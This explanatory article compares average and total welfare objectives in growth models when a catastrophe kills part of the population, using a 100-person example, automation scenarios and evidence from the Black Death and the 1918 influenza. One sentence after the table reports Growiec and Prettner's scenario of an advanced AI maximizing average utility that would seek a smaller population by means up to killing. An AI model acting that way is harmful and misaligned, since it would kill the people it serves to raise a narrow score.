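# Average and total welfare in growth models when a catastrophe kills part of the population

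## Growth models, welfare objectives and the value of a life

Economists who study long-run growth compare possible futures with a welfare objective, a formula that combines population and each person's consumption into a single score. The two standard formulas are the average objective, which counts utility (a numerical measure of well-being) per person alive at each date, and the total objective, which multiplies that figure by the number of people. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) use objectives of this kind to weigh the growth that advanced artificial intelligence might bring against the chance that it leads to catastrophe.

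If a disease kills half of humanity and leaves every machine and building intact, output in a standard growth model falls because fewer people work, but by less than half because each survivor has twice as much equipment. Output per survivor therefore rises, and so does average welfare. Total welfare falls, because each survivor's utility would have to double to make up for the people who died, and a moderate rise in income does not achieve that. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) name the Black Death, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19 as events whose assessment depends on whether one uses average or total welfare. In an earlier version, they called the death of 20 percent of a country's people a "profound tragedy" even if each survivor's consumption stayed constant, in which case average welfare would not change.

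### Output, saving and the planner

A growth model is a small set of equations describing how an economy's output changes over decades. Output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings and other produced equipment), labour, and technology A, which determines how much people can produce with given equipment and effort. If everyone works, labour equals the population N, and economists write Y = F(K, AN). People consume part of the output and save the rest. Savings become new capital, while some of the old capital wears out. Each generation therefore inherits the capital the previous one left, however many people there are to use it.

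Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. To answer such questions, economists imagine a social planner who controls consumption and saving and chooses the feasible path for the economy with the highest welfare score. This lets economists separate what is best according to a given objective from what markets or governments would actually do.

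The planner's score depends on utility, which Ramsey illustrated with a made-up table. A family with £150 a year has 2 units of utility, and a family with £200 has 3. An income of £300 gives 4 units, £500 gives 5, £1,000 gives 6, £2,000 gives 7, and £5,000 gives 8, the most that any income can provide. Going from 2 units to 3 takes an extra £50 a year, while going from 7 to 8 takes an extra £3,000. An extra pound adds less to people's well-being the richer they are, which is called diminishing marginal utility. Under Ramsey's rule, a family with £500 a year and these utilities should save about £300 of it, which Ramsey conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

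A planner also has to compare utility today with utility later. Discounting multiplies utility t years ahead by a weight e^(−ρt), which shrinks at the rate ρ per year. At a rate of about three-quarters of a percent, utility a century away counts roughly half as much as utility now. Growiec and Prettner use rates between 0.2 and 5 percent, so the weight halves about every 350 years at the lowest rate and every 14 years at the highest. After a catastrophe, ρ determines how much the descendants who would have been born over the following centuries count relative to the people who died.

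Ramsey called discounting future welfare "ethically indefensible", though he worked out its consequences anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), economists have mostly favoured a positive discount rate and philosophers a rate of zero. One argument for a positive rate is that capital is productive. Because a unit saved today grows into more than one unit later, a planner who does not discount will ask early generations to give up a great deal for later ones.

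For the calculations economists need a specific utility function. Jones uses the form with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which makes a person's reluctance to gamble a given share of consumption the same at every level of wealth:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person and γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as c rises. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. When γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū, however high consumption rises. Growiec and Prettner try values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, because most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range.

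The constant ū does not affect how a planner divides consumption among a fixed number of people over time, because it adds the same amount to every plan. It matters when a plan changes how many people are alive. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and with γ above 1 the rest of the formula is negative, so without a large enough ū every life would have lower utility than death.

### The average and total objectives

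With utility and discounting in place, the average objective is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt,

where the integral adds up the discounted utility of all dates from now on. The total objective puts population inside the sum:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt.

A more general form raises population to a power ν, the number exponent:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t)^ν u(c(t)) dt.

Setting ν to 0 gives the average objective and setting it to 1 gives the total objective. Values in between give weight to population size, but each additional person adds less than the last. With ν at one half, a population four times as large counts for twice as much at the same utility per head. Growiec and Prettner present this general form. *Optimal Location of Economic Activity and Population Density* (Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues, 2020) uses a range of objectives between average and total to study where a planner would locate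 production.

In many growth models the difference between these objectives is easy to overlook because it amounts to a change in the discount rate. If population grows at a steady rate n, then N(t) = N₀e^(nt), and multiplying this by the discount weight gives N₀e^(−(ρ−n)t). The total objective then has the same form as the average objective, with ρ − n in place of ρ, and the general form has the rate ρ − νn. If ρ is 3 percent and n is 1 percent, the effective rate is 3 percent under the average objective, 2 percent under the total objective, and 2.5 percent when ν is one half. Growiec and Prettner use this equivalence to apply one set of simulations to several objectives. It holds only while population grows steadily. When a catastrophe suddenly kills part of the population, the weight N^ν falls at once, and no adjustment of the discount rate reproduces that fall.

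Ramsey did not need to choose between the formulas, because he assumed a community of constant size. Total utility was then average utility times a fixed number, so the same plan was best under both. The choice arose in the 1960s, when economists added population growth to his framework. In *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, Koopmans (1965) summed utility per head over time, and explained that in this scheme "mere numbers do not give one generation an edge over another". David Cass's model of the same year, which became the other standard reference, also discounted per-capita utility at ρ alone, according to the *Population Growth* page of the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website. Cass and Koopmans thus both used the average form, although Growiec and Prettner credit the total form to them and Ramsey.

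Koopmans also had a mathematical reason for counting per head. He wanted to avoid discounting, for the ethical reason Ramsey gave. But if population grows forever and every person counts equally, later generations carry ever more weight, and the planner can always raise the score by postponing the reward for today's saving a little longer, so no best plan exists. Koopmans concluded that weighting by population forces the planner to discount the future at a positive rate, whereas counting per head does not. This argument concerns infinite sums in a growing population and has little bearing on whether a death in a given year is a loss. Koopmans distinguished the weight given to numbers when adding up utility across generations from the value of population size in itself, and noted that all of the paper's utility functions were neutral about the latter.

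Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz helped the total form gain support by defending it in 1970. The HET Website also favors it, on the grounds that it treats people equally. The average objective gives each generation the same weight whatever its size, so a member of a large generation counts for less than a member of a small one. The total objective gives every person living at a given date the same weight, so large generations count for more. However, it requires ρ to exceed n, because otherwise the sum may again be infinite.

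In all of these models, the planner could not alter the path of population. In 1989, Robert Barro and Gary Becker made the number of births a choice inside the model by bringing parents' altruism and the costs of raising children into growth theory (Nishimura 2016). Parents in their model care less about each child the more children they have, so the family's objective multiplies its descendants' utility by their number raised to a power below 1. This is the general form with ν between 0 and 1, though Barro and Becker meant it to describe what parents want, and a planner need not share parents' preferences.

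Economists often call the total objective Benthamite and the average objective Millian. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, judged actions by the sum of the happiness they produce. Nerlove, Razin and Sadka (1982), in *Population size and the social welfare functions of Bentham and Mill*, trace John Stuart Mill's link to the average objective to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who attributed it to Mill in a review of a book by the philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

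Koopmans also proposed a method for choosing between objectives. He thought optimal growth was too unfamiliar a problem for anyone to settle on an objective in advance, so he suggested "logical experiments", in which one applies each objective to a simple model, works out which growth path is best by that objective, and only then decides whether to accept it. Applying the objectives to a model in which half the population dies is an experiment of this kind, and a more severe test than those Koopmans ran.

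### What a year of life is worth

Under the total objective a planner has to trade people against consumption, and this requires an exchange rate. Jones defines it as

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The numerator is the utility of living one year at consumption c. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one extra dollar, converts this into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be 1. In practice v is larger because marginal utility diminishes. The first few thousand dollars a year keep a person fed and housed, so they add far more utility than the last few thousand, while u′(c) is the utility of only an extra dollar on top of c.

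Economists estimate v starting from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. They usually infer the VSL from wages. Suppose a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year and employers must pay $1,000 more per year to fill it. Ten thousand workers in such jobs together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure describes how people respond to small risks and is not meant as the price of a particular person's life.

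Jones takes a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for an American aged 40 with another 40 years to live, which makes each remaining year worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Adhami and colleagues do the same calculation for 2006 with the $7.4 million VSL that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses. A year of life is then worth $185,000 and consumption per person is $38,000, so v is 4.87. Neither calculation discounts the remaining years. The inputs are also uncertain, and the US Department of Transportation has suggested evaluating safety rules with a range of VSLs from $4 million to $10 million.

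The figure of 6 applies to one country at one level of income. With the CRRA function, v(c) equals ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), and in the log case it equals ū + log c. Economists choose ū so that v matches its observed value. If today's American consumption is 1 unit and v is 6, then ū is 6 with log utility and 7 when γ is 2. The two functions give different values of v at other levels of consumption. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow about 55-fold under log utility, but by only 57 percent when γ is 2. Using the log form, Adhami and colleagues put v for the United States at slightly under 2 in 1820 and nearly 5 in 2019, when Ethiopia's was still just under 2.

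The exchange rate enters the total objective in a simple way. For small changes, Adhami and colleagues show, welfare measured in units of consumption grows at the rate

v(c)·g_N + g_c,

where g_N is the growth rate of population and g_c that of consumption per person. One percent more people is worth v percent more consumption for everyone. With the number exponent the first term becomes ν·v(c)·g_N, and under the average objective it vanishes. Across 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year, while welfare on the total objective grew by 6.2 percent. Mexico, whose population tripled, moves from the 36th percentile of the growth ranking to the 88th, and Germany falls to the 11th.

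Using v for catastrophes extrapolates beyond the evidence. Wage data show how much extra pay people want for accepting a slightly higher risk of death, and the calculation assumes that every year of a life is worth as much as the marginal year. Adhami and colleagues regard this as a natural baseline and rerun their results with a VSL 50% smaller and 50% larger. The growth formula is exact only for small changes, so for the loss of half a population one has to compute N^ν·u(c) before and after.

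### Extinction and partial population loss

A partial population loss is a catastrophe that kills a fraction ψ of the population, where 0 < ψ < 1. The remaining (1 − ψ)N people inherit the capital and continue to produce and consume. After extinction, the models assign zero utility to every date, so both the average and the total objective lose all future utility. This is why population drops out of the decision rule in Jones's simple model, where N multiplies both the gains from growth and the losses from extinction.

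Jones remarks in the conclusion that the model's planner treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of human extinction, because any given individual has the same chance of dying in both cases. Under the total objective, the two are equivalent if the survivors' consumption is unchanged, since the expected number of people alive is the same. Jones adds that many people instinctively feel the two risks should not be treated the same.

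## What the death of half the population does to each objective

A small example shows how much inherited capital raises survivors' consumption when part of the population dies, and how much average and total welfare change. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any actual catastrophe.

### One hundred people and their capital

Suppose 100 people own 100 units of capital and produce

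Y = K^α N^(1−α), with α = 1/3.

With this function, 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent, and 1 percent more people raise it by two-thirds of a percent. When markets are competitive, α equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In the macroeconomics lectures *EC2*, Wagner (2025) puts this share at about one-third for many countries.

People consume a fixed share of output, so consumption per person is proportional to output per person. Each person consumes 1 unit today, and utility is 6 + log c, so everyone starts with a utility of 6. With log utility, this is also the value of a year of life, so the example matches Jones's estimate for the United States.

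Now 50 people die and all the capital remains. Output falls 37 percent, from 100 to 100^(1/3) × 50^(2/3) = 63. Only 50 people share it, so output per survivor rises 26 percent, to 1.26. The deaths reverse what economists call capital dilution, the spreading of capital over more people.

Average utility rises from 6 to 6 + log 1.26, or about 6.23. Total utility falls from 600 to about 312. To bring the total back to 600, each survivor would need a utility of 12, which takes about 403 times today's consumption. If γ were 2 instead of 1, no amount of consumption would be enough, because each person's utility would stay below 7 and the total for 50 people below 350.

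The catastrophe lowers total utility as much as a 94 percent fall in consumption would if all 100 people had lived, but it raises average utility as much as a 26 percent rise in everyone's consumption would.

The inherited capital makes little difference to total utility. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model a pandemic that kills a random fraction ψ of the population and leaves everyone else's consumption unchanged. Under that assumption, average utility in the example would stay at 6 and total utility would fall to 300. The extra capital therefore makes up for 12 of the 300 units that would otherwise be lost, or 4 percent. Martin and Pindyck also find that society would pay much more to prevent the deaths of a given fraction of people than to prevent everyone's consumption from falling by the same fraction. The example is consistent with this, since halving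 the consumption of 100 living people would leave total utility at 531.

### One more death

The general rule comes from looking at a single additional death. The person who dies no longer consumes c. Output also falls, because that person no longer works, and the consumption this work provided was (1 − α)c. The survivors therefore have αc more to consume between them, and each unit is worth u′(c) in utility. Against this stands the dead person's utility, u(c), which equals v(c)·c·u′(c) by the definition of v. The change in total utility is

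−u(c) + α·c·u′(c) = −c·u′(c)·(v(c) − α).

Total welfare falls whenever v exceeds α. In the example, c·u′(c) equals 1, so one death removes 6 units of utility, and the inherited capital gives the survivors a third of a unit in total. This offsets about an eighteenth of the loss, leaving a net loss of 5.67 units.

Each death changes average utility by +α·c·u′(c)/N, where α is the capital share at the point where the death occurs. This change is positive for any positive α, and with 100 people it is 0.0033. The dead person's utility does not appear in the expression, so it makes no difference whether that person's life was good or bad. The result holds for any production function in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

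Since α is at most 1 in these models, total welfare always falls if v is above 1. Jones repeats an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v should not be below 1, because people would certainly give up an amount equal to their consumption to have that consumption. But the standard utility functions give a v below 1 when people are poor enough. With Jones's figures for the United States, v falls below one-third only for people who consume less than about $140 a year under log utility, or less than about $7,600 when γ is 2. Below those levels, a planner with the total objective would also count a death as a gain. This result depends on where the function places the zero of utility.

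### How much weight on numbers is enough

With the number exponent ν, the score at each date is N^ν·u(c), and one more death changes it by

−N^(ν−1)·c·u′(c)·(ν·v(c) − α).

A death lowers the score only if ν is greater than α/v. With a capital share α of one-third and v equal to 6, the threshold is about 0.06. It rises to 0.17 if α is 1, its highest possible value.

When half the population dies, one has to compare the scores before and after, but the threshold for ν barely moves, from 0.056 to 0.055. With ν at 0.05, the score rises by 0.3 percent. At 0.1 it falls by 3 percent, and at one half it falls by 27 percent. An exponent of 0.1 makes the catastrophe a loss even though it is still very close to the average objective, since a population twice as large counts for only 7 percent more at the same utility per head.

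The perverse result therefore arises only under the pure average objective and objectives close to it, not under every objective that gives additional people less than full weight. In a 2023 presentation, Adhami and colleagues say the usual focus on per-capita growth "puts zero weight on having more people", which they call extreme. They imagine two countries with identical technological progress. One keeps its population constant while consumption per person rises, and the other keeps consumption per person constant while its population grows. The per-capita measure shows progress only in the first, although both have the same production possibilities.

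The threshold is higher where v is lower. Adhami and colleagues find that v has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960, which gives a threshold of about 0.11 when the capital share is one-third and about 0.33 when it is 1. For a country with v at 2, the thresholds are 0.17 and 0.5. In the second case, a planner who weighted population by its square root would be indifferent to one more death. But an economy that ran on capital alone would probably be rich and so have a higher v. If v were 10, its threshold would be 0.1.

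### Capital per person drifts back

The example so far covers only the moment after the deaths. What happens next depends on how much people save. In the Solow model, the simplest account, they save a constant fraction s of output each year. Part of this saving replaces worn-out capital, and the rest equips new workers and keeps up with improving technology. Keeping capital per effective worker constant requires annual saving of (n + g + δ) times the capital stock, where n is population growth, g is technological progress and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Before the catastrophe, saving equals this amount.

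Afterwards each survivor has twice as much capital to maintain, but output per survivor, and with it saving, has risen by only 26 percent. Saving is no longer enough and capital per survivor shrinks. Near the long-run path, the gap closes at the rate

(1 − α)(n + g + δ).

Wagner uses 6 percent for n + g + δ, based on population growth and technological progress of 1 to 2 percent each and depreciation of 3 to 4 percent. The gap shrinks by two-thirds of 6 percent, or 4 percent, a year, so half of it disappears in about 17 years.

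In the example, output per survivor starts 26 percent above the path it would have followed without the deaths. It is 14 percent above that path after 17 years, 7 percent after 35 and half a percent after a century. Total output starts 37 percent below its old path, and the gap widens to 50 percent as the capital stock shrinks to fit the smaller population.

Estimates of this speed differ. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, find that economies close about 7 percent of the gap per year, which implies a half-life of 10 years. They attribute the slower estimates in earlier work partly to statistical methods that are biased when technology undergoes random shocks. However, treating education as a second kind of capital, with its own share of one-third, lowers the predicted rate to 2 percent and lengthens the half-life to 35 years.

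Because the rise in consumption per survivor fades, the gain in average welfare is smaller, but it never becomes a loss. With log utility and a discount rate of 2 percent, the temporary gains are worth as much as a permanent 9 percent rise in consumption. The equivalent permanent rise is 1 percent at a discount rate of 0.2 percent and 15 percent at a rate of 5 percent. More patient planners see less benefit in the deaths because they give more weight to the decades after the gain has gone. Average welfare still rises if the planner can choose the saving rate, because a planner with more capital per survivor can always follow the old plan and let people consume the surplus.

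Under the total objective, the loss persists. In the Solow model, population resumes its normal growth from the lower level, so at every later date there are half as many people as there would have been. If survivors instead had larger families until the population recovered, total welfare would recover too. But the recovery would lower average welfare, because more people would again share the capital.

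### When output no longer depends on people

Growiec and Prettner describe an economy in which this return stops. They divide the inputs to production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the information to direct them. Machines are hardware, while human thought and computer programs are software. Programs run on chips that people can manufacture in any quantity, so if programs can replace human thought in every task, adding capital adds both kinds of input. As capital per person grows, human work becomes a negligible part of the total, and output approaches a constant multiple of K.

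In the example, α is now 1. The death of 50 people leaves output at 100, so each survivor's consumption doubles. Average utility rises to 6.69, and total utility falls to 335. Average utility rises much more than before because each death frees more consumption for the survivors. In an ordinary economy, a person consumes c and contributes (1 − α)c by working, so a death frees only the difference. In a fully automated economy, people contribute nothing to output, so each death frees all of that person's consumption.

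The gain also lasts, because there are no diminishing returns when output is proportional to capital. A survivor with twice the capital produces and saves twice as much, which is exactly enough to maintain the larger stock and expand it at the old rate. Capital per survivor therefore stays at twice its old path forever. This agrees with the convergence formula, since 1 − α is zero.

The table extends the example to capital shares between one-third and 1, keeping n + g + δ at 6 percent and v at 6.

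| Capital share α | Rise in output per survivor | Average utility (6 before) | Total utility (600 before) | Half-life of the gain | ν above which one more death is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 26% | 6.23 | 312 | 17 years | 0.06 |
| 1/2 | 41% | 6.35 | 317 | 23 years | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | 59% | 6.46 | 323 | 35 years | 0.11 |
| 1 | 100% | 6.69 | 335 | does not fade | 0.17 |

Automation thus makes the perverse gain in average utility larger and permanent, while total utility still falls by 44 percent. Growiec and Prettner write that if an advanced AI system built to maximize average utility one day ran such an economy, it would prefer a small population and might pursue it by any means from birth control to killing.

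The gain from the deaths may not change as smoothly on the way to full automation as the table suggests. In Growiec and Prettner's account of partial automation, machines cannot replace human thought in some essential tasks, so people remain a bottleneck however much capital there is. Output then depends mainly on the number of people and their skills. If half of them die, output falls by nearly half and the survivors gain little. The gain could therefore be smaller than today's in an economy that has automated most but not all essential tasks, and much larger than today's in one that has automated everything.

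How much the gain adds to average welfare also depends on growth and on the shape of utility. Growiec and Prettner think a fully automated economy might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. At a continuous rate of 20 percent, consumption doubles in three and a half years, so the deaths put the survivors three and a half years ahead on the growth path. Under log utility, each doubling adds the same amount of utility however rich people are, and with a discount rate of 2 percent, the average score rises by about 4 percent. When γ is 2, another doubling adds far less utility for people who are already very rich, and the average score rises by less than 1 percent. Under the average objective, the death of half of humanity in such an economy therefore counts as close to harmless for the values of γ above 1 that Growiec and Prettner prefer.

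### Fewer people, fewer ideas

All the variations so far assume that technology advances by itself, whereas in semi-endogenous growth theory people produce it. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same design for a spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. A larger population has more researchers, who find more ideas.

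In a simple version of the model, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate

R/A^β,

where R is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3. When growth is steady, A is then proportional to R^(1/3). If a constant fraction of people do research, long-run income per person is proportional to population raised to the power of one-third.

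Halving the population forever would then make long-run income per head 21 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Jones uses one-third for the exponent in an accounting of American growth, but other values could fit. He notes that the data provide only one number, the contribution of ideas to growth, from which to infer both the exponent and the increase in research effort.

In this model, survivors keep all existing ideas, so their productivity is unchanged on the first day. But research effort has halved, so new ideas arrive at half the previous rate. The stock of ideas falls further and further behind its old path, while the gain from inherited capital fades.

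Combining the two effects requires an assumption about how research would have grown without the catastrophe. In Jones's accounting, the number of researchers rises by about 3 percent a year and ideas add 1 percent a year to income. With these rates and the Solow figures used earlier, income per survivor starts 26 percent above its old path and falls back to it after about 28 years. It is roughly 10 percent below that path after 50 years and 18 percent below after a century.

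The catastrophe can therefore count as a harm even under the average objective. In this illustration it does when the discount rate is below about 2.5 percent. At higher rates the early gain outweighs the later loss. The harm arises because the people who died would have made later generations richer. The average gives no weight to the loss of their own lives. In the long run the effect of one more death on total utility becomes −c·u′(c)·(v(c) + 1/3), since each death now reduces other people's consumption instead of raising it.

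This loss could be smaller if a plague were confined to one small country. Each survivor would have more capital, and ideas would keep arriving from abroad at almost the same rate. The model applies to all of humanity, or at least to everyone who shares in the same research. Jones warns against applying it to single countries, because Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only through their own inventions.

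Survivors also gain from having more land and other natural resources per person. Eden and Kuruc (2023) describe the long-run effect of population on income per head as depending on whether this gain outweighs the loss of ideas that a larger population would have produced, which they call one of the oldest open questions in economics. Unlike machines, land does not wear out, so each survivor's larger share of it is permanent. If natural resources earned a tenth of all income (an assumed figure), the gain from them would reduce the long-run loss from 21 percent to about 9 percent.

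The research channel weakens if machines take over the search for ideas, a possibility Jones also considers. If the number of machines does not depend on the number of people, a catastrophe that spares the machines no longer slows discovery. But automating research alone may only delay the slowdown. As long as production needs workers, half the population will eventually maintain only half the capital, including the capital used for research. Automating production as well removes the research channel completely and makes the survivors' gain from inherited capital permanent.

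### Destroyed capital and lost skills

Many catastrophes would not leave capital intact. Martin and Pindyck note that most economic work on disasters has concentrated on events that destroy capital or make it less productive, and has paid less attention to deaths. In the example, if a catastrophe kills a fraction ψ of the people and destroys a fraction d of the capital, output per survivor is multiplied by

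((1 − d)/(1 − ψ))^α.

If a catastrophe kills half the people and destroys half the capital, nothing changes for the survivors, so average utility stays at 6 while total utility halves to 300. If a war kills half the people and destroys three-quarters of the capital, output per survivor falls by 21 percent and average utility falls to 5.77. A planner maximizing average utility would want to prevent the war only because of the lost capital, and would want to prevent it less if it killed more people but destroyed the same amount of capital.

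The harm from destroyed capital also fades, since people can rebuild. After the Second World War, output per worker in West Germany was less than a third of its pre-war level, according to the teaching text *Using the Solow Growth Model*, and the economy closed half the gap to its old growth path within 12 years. But in an economy where output is proportional to capital, the loss would be permanent for the same reason that the gain is.

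Capital can also survive but be useless, like a power station without engineers. The production function in the example assumes that each survivor can work productively with twice as many machines. If people and machines were harder to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), output per survivor would rise by 20 percent instead of 26. If every machine needed its own operator, half the machines would stand idle and output per survivor would not rise. Growiec and Prettner mention an extreme case in which humans depend on machines that only the AI system that designed them can operate, and that system stops working. People would then have to rebuild with their own labour, and might fall back to a primitive level of technology.

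The deaths may also make survivors less productive. With a capital share of one-third, the 26 percent gain disappears if survivors' average skill falls by 29 percent. Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach object to Solow-type models on these grounds in *Thinking About the Long-Run Economic Costs of AIDS*. For countries with severe epidemics, such models predict slower growth in total output but faster growth in output per person. Some economists have tried to overturn the second prediction by adding medical costs that reduce saving, or reduced productivity among the infected, but these additions often changed it only modestly.

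Bell and colleagues argue that the important damage occurs between generations. Firms lose trained workers, schools lose teachers, and children lose the parents who would have taught them and paid for their education. In their model, a child's skill as an adult equals

z × g(e) × Λ + 1,

where Λ is the combined skill of the parents who are still alive, z measures how well parents pass skills on, and g(e) rises with schooling e. As an illustration, let each parent have a skill of 2, z be one-half and g(e) be 1. A child with two living parents then reaches a skill of 3, a child with one reaches 2, and an orphan reaches 1. Those children have less to pass on to their own, and poor families may take their children out of school, so a large enough wave of deaths can trap part of a population in poverty.

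In that model average welfare also falls, because deaths are concentrated among parents while their children are young, which does more damage than deaths spread evenly over all ages. Young (2004), in *The Gift of the Dying*, weighs the loss of education against lower fertility and reaches the opposite conclusion for South Africa, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether survivors end up richer.

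### Who inherits the capital

The example also assumes that every survivor has the same consumption, which means that the survivors share the dead people's capital equally. A planner could arrange this, but ordinary inheritance would divide the capital unequally.

The assumption matters less than one might expect in an economy that needs workers. Before the catastrophe, each person in the example receives two-thirds of a unit of income from work and a third from capital. Afterwards, labour is scarce, so wages rise by 26 percent, including for people who inherit nothing. Each unit of capital earns 37 percent less because fewer people work with it.

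Suppose that everyone owned one unit of capital before the catastrophe and that only 5 of the 50 survivors inherit the capital of the dead. The other 45 then each have an income of 1.05, because their higher wages slightly outweigh the lower return on their capital. The 5 heirs each have an income of 3.15. Average utility is 6.16, compared with 6.23 under equal sharing.

A fully automated economy has no wages that could rise. If the same 5 people inherit, each heir consumes 11 units, while the other 45 survivors each still own one unit of capital and consume 1 unit, as before. Average utility rises to 6.24 instead of 6.69, and the whole increase comes from the heirs. The doubling of consumption that makes the result so extreme under full automation therefore depends on someone redistributing the capital.

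## Survivors' incomes after the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and AIDS

Under the average objective, losing part of the population is harmless only if the survivors end up at least as well off as people were before. Growth models imply that they will when capital survives and people can use it, but epidemics also ruin harvests, close markets and orphan children. Measurements and simulations of survivors' incomes after the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and AIDS give different results for different epidemics and countries.

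### The Black Death

The plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and killed between 30 and 50 percent of the people of Europe and the Middle East within about five years. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) put the average death rate across 274 European localities at 40 percent, with about 50 percent in Italy and 55 percent in England. The epidemic comes close to the example of the 100 people because it left equipment, buildings, land and livestock untouched. Death rates also seem to have varied between cities by chance. Venice and Florence lost about 60 percent of their people while Milan largely escaped, and death rates had no relation to a city's size, density or access to trade. This randomness makes it easier to treat later changes in income as effects of the deaths.

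Most survivors of the Black Death did not become richer at once. Crops went unharvested and building projects stopped. In England, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20 percent in two years, partly because a new law capped pay while prices rose by 27 percent. English output per head fell by 6 percent in the first year. But in Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 percent between 1348 and 1350, although output per head in northern Italy fell by about 1.5 percent.

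The gains in England came later. Wages roughly doubled, according to Voigtländer and Voth's *The Three Horsemen of Riches* (2012). They peaked in the mid-fifteenth century and declined as the population recovered, but stayed above their pre-plague level except in crisis years around the English Civil War. Output per head rose less, by about a third, and the gain lasted until the Industrial Revolution.

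The wage figures probably overstate how much better off the average survivor was. They come from craftsmen on large building projects and labourers on large farms, and they record pay but not how much people worked in a year. Jedwab and colleagues note that the number of holidays falling on a working day rose from 20–27 a year to about 40. Some labourers may have chosen more leisure, while others may not have found steady work. Part of the rise in wages also came at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell. The richest tenth of Europeans held 65 to 70 percent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50 percent by 1450. The increase of a third in output per head is therefore a better guide for comparing average welfare.

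England's population was about half its earlier size by 1377. Suppose that utility is logarithmic and that a year of life was worth two years of consumption, roughly the value that Adhami and colleagues estimate for the United States in 1820. If consumption rose by a third, average utility rose from 2 to 2.29, but total utility fell by 43 percent. Each survivor would have needed more than seven times the old consumption to restore total utility to its earlier level. Even the doubling of wages would have left it a third lower.

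The gain lasted much longer than inherited capital can explain. Extra capital per survivor wears out, and in the Solow example half the gain disappears in 17 years. But the main asset of a medieval economy was land, which does not wear out, so survivors could keep their advantage as long as the population stayed small. In the standard account, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, the population should have recovered soon, because people with higher incomes have more surviving children. The land is then divided among more people until incomes return to their earlier level.

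Voigtländer and Voth attribute the delay to death rates that rose with income. Richer survivors bought more manufactured goods, which drew people into cities, and early modern English cities had a death rate 1.8 times that of the countryside. Higher incomes also gave rulers more to tax and spend on war, and disease spread with marching armies and growing trade. In Voigtländer and Voth's model, incomes stayed high because people continued to die early, and these three forces can account for Europe's higher incomes in 1700 without any technological progress. Under an average objective, the continuing deaths would count as a gain, as would those from the plague itself.

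Another explanation, which Young attributes to historians, is that high wages drew more women into paid work and lowered fertility, which kept labour scarce and wages high for more than a century. Whether a population stays small through higher mortality or lower fertility matters greatly to the people living through it, but the average objective treats the two cases alike if consumption per head is the same.

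Not every country gained. In northern Italy incomes rose after the plague but declined from the sixteenth century onward. In Spain output per head fell and did not recover to its old level in the following centuries. Spain already had much land and few people, so extra land was worth little to the survivors, while the loss of customers and trading partners was serious. Jedwab and colleagues call this reasoning "Smithian", after Adam Smith. A smaller population supports a smaller market, in which people cannot specialise as much. Across Europe this effect worked against the gain from land, and which was larger varied by place.

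### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza killed a far smaller share of the population than the Black Death, but economic statistics for the period are much better. Martin and Pindyck cite the influenza to support their assumption that a pandemic can leave survivors' consumption unchanged. They write that it killed 4 to 5 percent of the populations of Europe and the United States with minimal impact on GDP.

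The death toll that Martin and Pindyck cite for the 1918 influenza is several times too high. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, compiled death rates for 48 countries and estimated that about 40 million people, or 2.1 percent of the world's population, died between 1918 and 1920. The United States lost 0.5 percent of its population and Italy 1.2 percent, and no European country in their data lost as much as 2 percent. Martin and Pindyck also cite an American death rate of 6.5 percent. Brainerd and Siegler (2003), in *The Economic Effects of the 1918 Influenza Epidemic*, give 0.66 percent, so the larger figure is probably a rate per thousand miscopied as a percentage. Because only about one American in 200 died, a small effect on American GDP is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the effects of a pandemic that kills one person in 20.

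Barro and colleagues estimated influenza's economic effect by comparing annual growth in GDP per head across 42 countries from 1901 to 1929. This effect is hard to separate from that of the First World War, which ended in the epidemic's worst year. They used each country's combat deaths to account for the war, and it helped that many countries with high influenza deaths had not fought in it. Each 1 percent of the population that died of influenza was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in GDP per head. At the worldwide death rate, this implies a fall of 6 percent in GDP per head and 8 percent in consumption. For the United States, which had a lower death rate, the implied fall in GDP is 1.5 percent.

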